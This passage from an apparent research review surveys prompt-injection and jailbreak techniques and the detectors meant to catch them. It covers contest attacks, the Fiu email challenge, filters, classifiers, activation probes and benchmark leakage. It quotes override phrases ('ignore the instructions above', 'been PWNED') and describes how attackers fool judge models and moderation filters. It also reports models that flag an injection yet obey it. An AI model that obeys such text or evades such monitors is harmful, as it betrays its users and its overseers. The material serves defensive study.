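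Players copied each other's favourite methods and soon moved on to new ones. Those who were attacked could see the text used against them. Most players began by asking directly. They later moved to a role play in which the model is a talking door with a new access code, and then to adding "artisanlib", a rare token that made GPT-3.5 behave strangely. People can therefore arrive at odd strings without a gradient search. Some players also used a simple syntax-based attack, copying the markers that separate messages in a chat.

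*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a competition in which 2,800 people from more than 50 countries wrote 600,000 prompts. Each of the ten challenges had a fixed template for a task such as translation, with a gap where competitors could put any text. In one example, the attacker tells the model to ignore the instructions above and announce that it has "been PWNED". An instruction override is the obvious way to try to make a model print a set phrase, so prompts from such a contest probably contain more overrides than messages from people who want forbidden advice do.

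The mix of techniques was different in a jailbreaking challenge with different aims. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorted the challenge's conversations by technique and found impersonation or fictional scenarios in 51% of them. Encoding and other disguises had the lowest success rate, at 9.4%. Automatic attacks had their own category, so some players apparently didn't write every prompt by hand.

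Contest players may also be more skilled than most attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks from a challenge designed to be adaptive, and its co-authors include staff of the security companies Trend Micro and HiddenLayer. Players don't risk a ban or prosecution, and the chance of a prize or a place on a leaderboard can make it worth spending hours on one target. But they have no reason to attempt anything the rules don't reward.

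### Six thousand emails to one assistant

A public challenge in 2026 came closer to an attack on a working agent. Irarrázaval invited anyone to email his assistant, Fiu, and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file (*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, 2026). Fiu ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a few lines of instructions never to reveal passwords or run commands in response to an email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret.

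Most of the tactics Irarrázaval describes resemble ordinary email fraud. People pretended to be an administrator, invented emergencies and compliance audits, or claimed somebody had already stolen the file. One posed as Fiu writing from the future. Several tried other languages, and one sent 20 variations in four minutes.

None of the 6,000 emails succeeded, which would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 2,000 if they had been independent attempts with the same chance of success. They weren't independent, because Fiu at first read them in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. After about 500 emails, it wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise. Irarrázaval then changed the setup so that Fiu read each email separately. An assistant that receives one malicious email among a hundred normal ones wouldn't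 have other attacks to warn it.

The attackers also had very little feedback. Answering everyone would have cost too much, so Irarrázaval told Fiu not to reply. It still could, and part of the challenge was persuading it to. Most senders couldn't find out how close they had come or adjust their next attempt. Irarrázaval thinks 20 emails back and forth would be more dangerous than 20 separate ones, and that weaker models might have done worse. The result is encouraging for a strong model facing single, mostly handwritten emails, but it is little evidence of how the model would do against an attacker who can see the replies and keep trying.

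## Do detectors built on research attacks catch simpler ones?

Many detectors built on research attacks miss simpler ones, but the kind of text a detector looks for matters more than how simple the attack is. Perplexity filters miss almost all readable jailbreaks. Text classifiers catch most role-play jailbreaks, which resemble their training data, but miss many plain instructions hidden in documents. In a comparison of eight detectors, most of which use a model's internal states, seven did worse on human-written jailbreaks than on GCG suffixes. A list of suspicious phrases catches most explicit overrides but only about a third of the injections that avoid those phrases.

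### Filters for strange text and suffixes

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity filter against two attacks on its Gemini model. The filter worked very well against Beam Search, which produces unreadable strings, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable text. Software generated both attacks, so readability rather than human authorship explains the difference in results.

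Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested the filter on 100 readable jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. It flagged none at any of five thresholds. The paper reports this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but those records reuse the same 100 prompts across six models and five thresholds. The result was also close to guaranteed, because the paper defines a "semantic" jailbreak partly by its having a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so the test can't show what share of the jailbreaks in circulation would pass. Further evidence comes from Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, which missed every human-written jailbreak in its test set.

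Some other defences rely on the attack being in a suffix. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker adds a 20-token suffix and the limit is at least 20, one of these versions is the original harmful request on its own. The method therefore provably catches such attacks at least as often as the filter catches plain requests. In a role-play script, the whole text carries the attack, so trimming the end doesn't leave a plain request. When Pratap and colleagues tested the method on their readable jailbreaks, the attack success rate was identical at every limit.

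SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. In its designers' tests, changing 10% of the characters cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, because GCG's suffixes stop working when a few characters change. Readable jailbreaks still work with typing errors, and in Pratap and colleagues' tests the random changes made some of them more successful. The proofs behind defences of this kind are sound, but they apply only to attacks with a short, fragile suffix.

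### Classifiers and the word "ignore"

Text classifiers can in principle recognise an instruction whether or not it looks strange. Chen, Li and colleagues tested this in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), using passages from 900 samples each of two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. GPT-4o wrote instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda, and the researchers inserted them with the five templates that Liu, Jia and colleagues had formalised. Chen's team took each classifier's highest-scoring label as its verdict and did not tune a threshold.

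The table shows results on TriviaQA with the instruction at the end of the passage.

| Detector | Clean passages flagged | Naive | Escape characters | Context-ignoring | Fake completion | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's classifier | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 23% | 0.4% | 28% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 69% | 69% | 79% | 71% | 78% |
| Chen and colleagues' own | 12% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

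The classifier from the security company Protect AI was trained on datasets of direct injections, where the attacker is the user. It detected almost nothing but requests to ignore earlier instructions. In both datasets and at every position, it caught at most 11% of the attacks without such a request, and it missed many of those with one. It would probably do better on the web pages described earlier, where most known injections are overrides, than on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, whose prompts don't tell the assistant to ignore anything.

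Chen and colleagues trained their own classifier on about 19,000 SQuAD passages. They left 40% of these clean and inserted an ordinary instruction, with no separator, into the rest. The classifier caught nearly every attack that used the other four templates, which is the clearest successful transfer in any of these studies. This makes sense because those templates only add something to a plain instruction, so a model that recognises the instruction doesn't need to recognise the separator. The training and test instructions also came from different sources, so the classifier hadn't just memorised them.

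The classifier transferred less well to new documents. It flagged none of the clean SQuAD passages but 12% of the clean TriviaQA ones, and two other models trained the same way flagged 11% and 27%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to TriviaQA's less fluent text. It may also be because TriviaQA's text comes from web pages, which often contain instructions to human readers. One passage, for example, includes a request to book a hotel room today. Training on fewer injected documents reduced the false alarms but lowered the detection rate by more.

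Classifiers trained only on injections at the start or end of a passage also did much worse when the instruction was elsewhere. A detector trained on one convenient format may therefore miss the same instruction placed a few lines further down.

Prompt Guard raised few false alarms here, but it flagged all 417 harmless requests in the study by Xin and colleagues described earlier. Those requests were instructions, such as a request to write a tutorial, whereas SQuAD and TriviaQA passages mostly state facts. Prompt Guard may therefore react to instructions in general, which would make it useful for checking documents but not for checking what users type.

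In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of detectors on attacks against web agents. Some detectors caught attacks that contained explicit written instructions with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed on attacks that contained none.

### When missed attacks work

A missed injection does no harm if the model ignores it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) checked whether the attacks that detectors miss are the ones that don't work. Biswas tested a later version of Protect AI's classifier, the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general model asked whether a text contained an injection.

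Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts from deepset, a public dataset of direct injections, then used that threshold in all the other tests. The table shows the share of each kind of text that each detector flagged.

| Text | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Qwen2.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play and other jailbreaks (396) | 86% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
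| Direct injections (263) | 45% | 47% | 16% | 69% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents (60) | 35% | 78% | 10% | 53% |
| Output hijacks in documents (150) | 31% | 31% | 3% | 20% |
| Clean documents (778) | 40% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |

All four detectors did well on jailbreaks, which are close to the data that the three classifiers' developers had in mind. A company worried about copied role-play scripts can therefore get reasonable protection from an existing classifier. However, the two Prompt Guard models also flagged 17% and 20% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak dataset, so their jailbreak rates overstate how well they work.

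The detectors were worst at catching the output hijacks, which are short instructions to answer in emoji, code or another language. These resemble the many web instructions that ask for garbage output, though the web versions often include an explicit override. Protect AI's classifier flagged a larger share of clean documents than of hijacked ones. Its AUROC on this test was 0.42, worse than chance, so changing the threshold wouldn't fix it. The Qwen judge had an AUROC of 0.91 and flagged almost no clean documents, so a lower threshold would have let it catch many more hijacks.

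Biswas then gave all 210 document injections to two small Qwen models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, and asked them to summarise the documents. The models had no added defence. The injections worked 41% of the time on the larger model and 43% on the smaller one.

| Detector | Target model | Missed attacks that worked | Caught attacks that would have worked | Working attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
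| Protect AI | 7B | 38% | 46% | 64% |
| Protect AI | 3B | 43% | 43% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 7B | 44% | 37% | 60% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 3B | 41% | 45% | 53% |

Missed attacks worked about as often as caught ones, so an operator can't assume that the misses are harmless. The last column is roughly what we would expect if a detector's misses were unrelated to whether an attack worked. Protect AI's classifier missed 68% of all 210 injections and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 56%, and each missed about the same share of the working attacks. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed nearly all the injections, including 97–98% of the working ones. Larger models might obey fewer of these instructions, and some of the successful attacks, such as one that produced a summary written in emoji, would do little damage.

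Biswas emphasises that when the detectors missed an attack, their average confidence that it was harmless was at least 0.99. This result is less informative than the miss rates, because the thresholds of the three classifiers nearly guarantee such high confidence. Protect AI's threshold, for example, was 0.028, so its classifier missed an attack only if it gave the attack a score below 0.028, which means a confidence above 0.97 that the attack was harmless.

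### Why a document hides an instruction

Biswas varied the wording of an instruction and the text around it separately to find out why the classifiers miss these injections. Protect AI's classifier gave harmless-sounding hijack instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own but 0.07 inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored them near zero in both settings and gave somewhat higher scores to instructions with harmful wording.

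To test whether length explained the drop, Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of either normal prose or meaningless padding. Protect AI's classifier scored the instructions 0.007 in the prose and 0.60 in the padding, so the ordinary text hid them, not the length. This helps explain why a detector can do well on a list of bare attack prompts but badly on the same kind of instruction inside an email.

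### A list of phrases against common overrides

If real attackers copy a few phrases, a filter that only recognises those phrases might be enough. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports tests of such a filter, a set of 26 handwritten pattern detectors in Munirathinam's own open-source tool. The table shows what the filter caught with the tool's other detectors switched off.

| Test set | Attacks | Caught |
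|---|---|---|
| Sample from the LLMail-Inject contest | 1,000 | 97.8% |
| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 85.2% |
| Templates from Liu, Jia and colleagues | 200 | 64.0% |
| Garak, a scanner for model vulnerabilities | 5,968 | 55.2% |
| deepset, test portion | 60 | 1.7% |

The wording of the attacks explains most of this range. Across InjecAgent, Garak and the templates, the filter caught about 92% of explicit overrides and 99% of attempts to steal data, which often contain a web address or an account number. It caught about 37% of injections that read like ordinary requests. Of the 200 template attacks, it caught all 80 that told the model to ignore something and 48 of the other 120.

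The deepset attacks are mostly paraphrases, and the phrase filter caught one of the 60. Biswas found that Protect AI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly half of the attacks in the full dataset. However, on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain typical attack words, the phrase filter flagged 0.9% of the prompts, compared with 46% for Protect AI's classifier and 19% for Prompt Guard 2 at Biswas's thresholds. On AgentDojo, the filter flagged 11% of the harmless tasks.

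A phrase list is therefore an easy first check for common overrides, but it misses most of what a moderately careful attacker would write. The LLMail-Inject result is encouraging because people wrote those attacks to beat a defence. However, the sample contained no harmless emails, and Munirathinam says direct overrides dominate it.

### Large models as detectors

A general model that reads a whole page should depend less on particular phrases. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 had F1 scores between 87 and 90 but flagged 19–28% of the harmless pages. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Another detector, Jev 1.13, had similar F1 scores and flagged 12–14% of the harmless pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the large models.

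Converting pages to Markdown, a simple text format, also lowered the share of attacks caught by 14–16 percentage points, even though the full injection was still there.

Older and smaller judges can be very sensitive to the type of document. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an instructed Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters flagged 3% of clean SQuAD passages but 76% of clean TriviaQA ones. Attackers can also target a judge directly if it follows instructions. Biswas took about 210 malicious inputs and added a sentence to each, claiming that the content was verified as safe and telling the judge to answer "No". The Qwen judge's miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The two classifiers caught far more of the altered inputs. Prompt Guard 2's miss rate fell from 56% to 4%, presumably because the added sentence resembled the attacks it was trained on.

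A model can recognise an injection and still obey it. *BrowseSafe++* tested models on the same pages, once as detectors and once as agents with a task. When a model followed an injection as an agent, it had flagged the same injection as a detector 74% of the time. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2%. Operators therefore need to run detection as a separate step and act on the result.

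### Detectors that read a model's internal states

Some detectors examine the model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, so they might recognise an attack by its effect on the model, whatever its wording. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors on ten kinds of jailbreak and four open models. The jailbreaks included GCG suffixes and a set of human-written prompts, all carrying harmful requests from AdvBench. The harmless prompts came from ToxicChat and OR-Bench, a set of innocent questions that sound dangerous.

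The table averages each detector's AUROC over the four models.

| Detector | What it examines | GCG suffixes | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | Changes from layer to layer | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| SelfDefend | The prompt, using a second language model | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| SmoothLLM | Responses to altered copies | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 0.75 | 0.43 |
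| SaP | Position relative to a "safe" region | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| HSF | Hidden states in the last layer | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| GradCuff | Gradients | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Seven of the eight detectors did worse on human-written jailbreaks than on GCG suffixes, with HSF the exception. The drop was small for MTK and SelfDefend, but the AUROC of HiddenDetect, SmoothLLM and GradSafe fell by 0.25 or more. A test with only GCG suffixes would have made these three look useful, even though HiddenDetect and SmoothLLM were little better than guessing on human-written prompts and GradSafe was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.15 on Vicuna. In the human-written results for Mistral, two pairs of detectors have identical scores to three decimal places, which may be a copying error, but leaving Mistral out doesn't change which detectors did worse.

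MTK is Zhang and colleagues' own detector. It compares a new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts:

1. At each layer of the model, it ranks the reference prompts by how close their internal states are to the new prompt's.
2. It records how high the nearest harmless prompts rank.
3. It flags the new prompt if these ranks change across the layers in a way that is unusual for harmless text.

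MTK is based on the idea that a jailbreak at first resembles a harmful request, then comes to resemble harmless ones as the model processes the wording that disguises it. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, which makes its results on human-written prompts more impressive. However, it had some advantage in this comparison because its reference and test prompts both include material from AdvBench and OR-Bench, although Zhang and colleagues say the two sets come from different datasets.

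They also say that simply comparing a prompt's meaning with known examples can identify hand-written jailbreaks like DAN almost perfectly. That may be true of close copies, but it is harder to reconcile with the human-written column as a whole, where most of the more elaborate detectors did badly. The method would also need up-to-date examples, since the prompts people share keep changing.

### Whole pipelines

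Xin and colleagues concluded that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested can be detected by at least one filter. Their evaluation is also the source of this report's first example of a pipeline. They posted it in December 2025, and the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published it in July 2026. The two versions have the same title, authors and main findings, so this report counts them as one study.

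The study tested six filters against ten jailbreak techniques from research papers. Most of these don't depend on unreadable suffixes. PAIR and TAP have a language model write and revise the prompt, DrAttack splits a request into pieces, ReNeLLM rewrites the request and puts it inside a scenario, and Crescendo builds up to it over several messages. The table shows how often attempts on GPT-4o passed both the input and output checks, whether or not the jailbreak worked.

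| Jailbreak | OpenAI moderation API | LlamaGuard | o3 as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| DrAttack | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| CodeChameleon | 41% | 13% | 2% |
| ReNeLLM | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| TAP | 35% | 28% | 2% |
| DeepInception | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Crescendo | 23% | 4% | 1% |

The conclusion is true but makes the filters look more useful than they are. PromptGuard alone nearly guarantees it, because it flags nearly everything. The conclusion still holds without PromptGuard because o3 caught nearly all the attempts on GPT-4o, but o3 is slow and raises more false alarms than LlamaGuard. Operators also have to choose filters before knowing which attack will come, and blocking every message that any of the six filters flagged would have blocked all the harmless requests too.

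Disguising a harmful request in readable text can make it much harder to detect. LlamaGuard flagged 96% of the plain harmful requests but only 38% of the PAIR prompts aimed at GPT-4o. GradSafe's detection rate varied even more, because it relies on the prompt being a meaningful request that makes sense when paired with the answer "Sure". On attacks against Mistral, it flagged 89% of TAP's prompts, 9% of DrAttack's and none of CodeChameleon's.

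Some of the published numbers can't be right. The paper reports that PromptGuard flagged 99% of the inputs for PAIR on GPT-4o, so at most 1% of the attempts could have passed both checks, but it also reports that 29% did. The broad differences between filters are more reliable than any single number.

These rates also apply only to attackers who don't adapt to the filter. In a small additional test, Xin and colleagues changed TAP so that it kept revising a prompt until the output also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate against Mistral with the filter rose from 28% to 88%, compared with 98% without a filter. Successful attacks took 2.5 rounds of revision on average, up from 1.8. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but an extra round of automated revision is little work for an attacker.

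### The missing experiments

None of these studies trains the same detector once on optimised suffixes and once on prompts from real users, then tests both versions on both kinds of attack at the same false-positive rate. That experiment would show how much of the gap comes from the training data. The existing comparisons change the detector, its training data and the harmless text at once. Chen and colleagues come closest, but their training and test attacks both come from research templates.

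The studies also don't test detectors on the 15,387 web instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected. A phrase search produced that collection, so a phrase filter's high score on it would mean little. The collection would be a better test of perplexity filters and of classifiers trained on other data, especially if each instruction stayed in its original page. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that detectors could also check for features such as unusual headers, imitation session markers and hidden text. Nobody has measured how many harmless pages have these features.

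## Why do benchmark scores overstate performance on new data?

Researchers usually test a detector on texts from the same datasets they trained it on. The detector can then score well by recognising which dataset a text comes from, and it does worse on texts from other sources. It can also fail on inputs much longer than its training texts or in a different format. Copies of the same text in the training and test data make these weaknesses harder to see.

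Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on AdvBench, where every text is a harmful request, and on old company emails from Enron, where every text is harmless. The easiest way to separate the two sources is to check whether a text looks like an email. That rule gives a perfect score on new samples from those sources, but it would label any malicious email harmless.

Many collections make this kind of shortcut possible because attacks and harmless texts are easier to gather separately. JailbreakDB, which *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* describes as the largest public set of jailbreaks, has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. Of the datasets that Fomin pooled, six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless texts and the rest contain both. One of the attack-only datasets, mosscap, has about 10,000 attempts to get a password out of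 a chatbot. Each attempt comes with the same instructions telling the model to protect the password, so a classifier that recognises those instructions will catch every attempt.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin used *linear probes* to measure the problem. These are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Fomin ran the model Llama 3.1 8B on each text and recorded 4,096 numbers from its last layer at the end of the user's message. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

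The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles all the texts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Every dataset therefore appears in both the training and the test data. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing avoids this:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
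3. Use it to score the texts in the missing dataset.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then compute one AUROC from all the scores.

The probe's AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation but 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn. The share of pairs in which a harmless text outscored an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Testing on the official test portions of six datasets didn't reveal this problem. The AUROC was 0.997 because the probe had trained on other texts from the same sources.

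Three other models had similar or larger gaps.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Held-out AUROC | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap should be 16.9 points going by the AUROCs beside it.)

Some of the drop may come from how the test combines results. The held-out AUROC mixes scores from 17 probes with different training data, and a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing for each. The best threshold for the Llama probe ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset.

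Accuracy on individual datasets avoids mixing the probes' scores, though it still depends on the threshold, which Fomin fixed at 0.5.

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Accuracy on its test portion | Accuracy when held out | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
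| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The gaps are approximate because the two accuracy columns use different samples. Still, the largest gap is on a dataset that is half attacks and half harmless texts, so the gaps can't come only from detectors recognising datasets that are all attacks or all harmless. The attacks in a mixed dataset may share a style or a few templates that don't occur elsewhere.

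It is also hard to predict which new dataset a detector will do badly on. When InjecAgent was held out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

### Which features are shortcuts?

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, which converts a model's activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any one text. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as role play. Fomin trained a probe on these features, then retrained it without each dataset in turn to see how much each feature's weight changed. A feature's *coefficient retention* is the lowest value of this ratio across all the datasets:

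retention = weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets

Here is a made-up example with two features and three datasets.

| Training data | Weight of feature A | Weight of feature B |
|---|---|---|
| All three datasets | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Without the emails | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Without the password attacks | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Without the jailbreaks | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Feature A's retention is 1.8 ÷ 2.0, or 0.9, so it is useful whichever dataset is missing. Feature B's retention is 0.4 ÷ 2.0, or 0.2, because most of its weight depends on the password attacks.

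Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. The Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to attacks. A feature that detects password theft would lose its weight if the only dataset about password theft were missing.

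Another classifier, trained on the same kind of features to identify a text's source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. So the information needed for a shortcut is easy to find. But when Fomin removed the Llama shortcuts, the average AUROC on mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes the small change to other features that carry the same information, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

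In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that probes rely on surface patterns. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. In a smaller test, GPT-4o then rephrased these versions, and the probes flagged at most 17% of them. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets.

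Their probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 56 to 99 points lower when the probes hadn't trained on either. These drops are much larger than Fomin's, probably because each probe had trained on only one set of attacks and one set of harmless prompts.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and training the classifier so that its internal features would not reveal the source dataset. The overall results ranged from 1.75 points worse to 0.7 points better.

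In the fix with the worst result, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset, then trained the probe. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail-Inject but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be that the signals that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the first also damages the second.

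In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) later added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. When they held out each of 13 datasets in turn, AUROC rose by up to about 4 points on average, though they don't claim that this closes the gap. Asking the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B", without explaining either label, worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign".

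### How the probe compares with production detectors

A probe that loses accuracy on new datasets may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared the Llama probe with Prompt Guard 2, LlamaGuard and an instructed Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that both detectors flagged the same share of harmless texts. The probe had never trained on the dataset it was scoring.

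| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37% | 49% | 37% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 46% | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97% | 29% | 27% | 15% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 64% | 56% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama as a judge | 4.4% | 86% | 60% | 7% | 32% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67% | 63% | 65% | 63% |

Fomin's claim that the probe leads on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates holds against LlamaGuard and the judge, but at a 0.4% rate Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many indirect injections as the probe. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms would have a reason to prefer Prompt Guard 2, except for detecting plain harmful requests. Its perfect score on password extraction may only mean that it flags the instructions all of those samples share.

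The judge's results depended heavily on how Fomin worded its task. In a smaller test of four wordings, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and the wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of harmless texts. A version with three examples caught 46% at a false positive rate of 3.5%, compared with 68% for the probe.

### Longer inputs and new formats

A change in length can do more damage than a change of dataset. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. They then tested them on kinds of input that were missing from the training data:

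- **Long prompts:** They placed a request before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless prompts of this kind averaged over 900,000 tokens.
- **Known jailbreaks:** They applied published jailbreaks to the harmful requests.
- **Rewritten requests:** Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each harmful request in a story.

They also used harmless traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. The table shows the results for the long prompts.

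| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring single tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
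| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe misses a short attack in a large amount of harmless code because it averages over the whole prompt. Similarly, a perplexity filter that scores the whole prompt misses a suffix attached to readable text.

The selected probe computes a weighted average score for every run of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. Relying on the highest-scoring single tokens catches every long attack, but a harmless prompt of nearly a million tokens is very likely to contain a few tokens that look suspicious. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

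Changing how the probe combines its scores therefore fixed most of the length problem, but Kramár and colleagues also needed varied training data to handle the other changes. Passing only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using that model on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although these estimates are highly uncertain.

The selected probe still missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the requests rewritten as stories. Even the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge missed 21% of the rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

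### Copies in the training and test data

If a test text has a near copy in the training data, a detector can classify it correctly by having memorized the copy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) estimates the effect for classifiers that examine malware converted into images. On four datasets with many near copies, removing them lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points. Two datasets with few or no near copies showed no measurable loss.

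Templates can have a similar effect even when no two texts are identical. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts from a small set of task templates, documents and instructions. A classifier trained on a random 90% of the training pool was 100% accurate on the remaining 10%, but 70.1% of those held-out prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test with new documents, new instructions and three kinds of attack missing from training, including text encoded in schemes such as Base64.

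That fall overstates the effect of leakage, because the attacks had also changed. When Akhi added 24 examples of two kinds of attack missing from the training data, accuracy on a subset of the test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The classifier apparently needed only a few examples of each kind. Real attacks of the same kind would probably vary more than prompts from one generator, so 24 examples might help less in practice.

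A large attack set can also contain very few different requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines the jailbreak data released with MTK, one of the detectors compared earlier. In one group of suffix attacks, the prompts all contained the same harmful request and differed almost only in their suffixes. A detector could appear to recognise the suffixes when it had only learned to recognise the request, so the paper introduces a replacement group with 850 different requests.

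Copying between datasets is a separate problem. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. When a tester holds out one dataset, the probe still trains on the copies in the others, although the paper says that leave-one-dataset-out testing removes the leakage. The held-out results on harmless texts may therefore be slightly too good.

*ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (Narendra, 2026) checked for paraphrases as well as exact copies. About 15% of AdvBench and 10% of HarmBench closely matched the meaning of a text in another attack dataset, although AdvBench had little word-for-word overlap. Narendra excluded both and held out one attack dataset and one harmless dataset at the same time. Probes on four safety models then averaged between 77% and 92% accuracy, weighting attacks and harmless texts equally.

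Holding out one dataset of each kind is a stricter test than holding out a single dataset, but it may still leave a shortcut. Some of Narendra's indirect attacks come from tool output, while the harmless texts are ordinary requests and company email. A probe could learn to associate tool output with attacks, and this rule would still work with those datasets held out.

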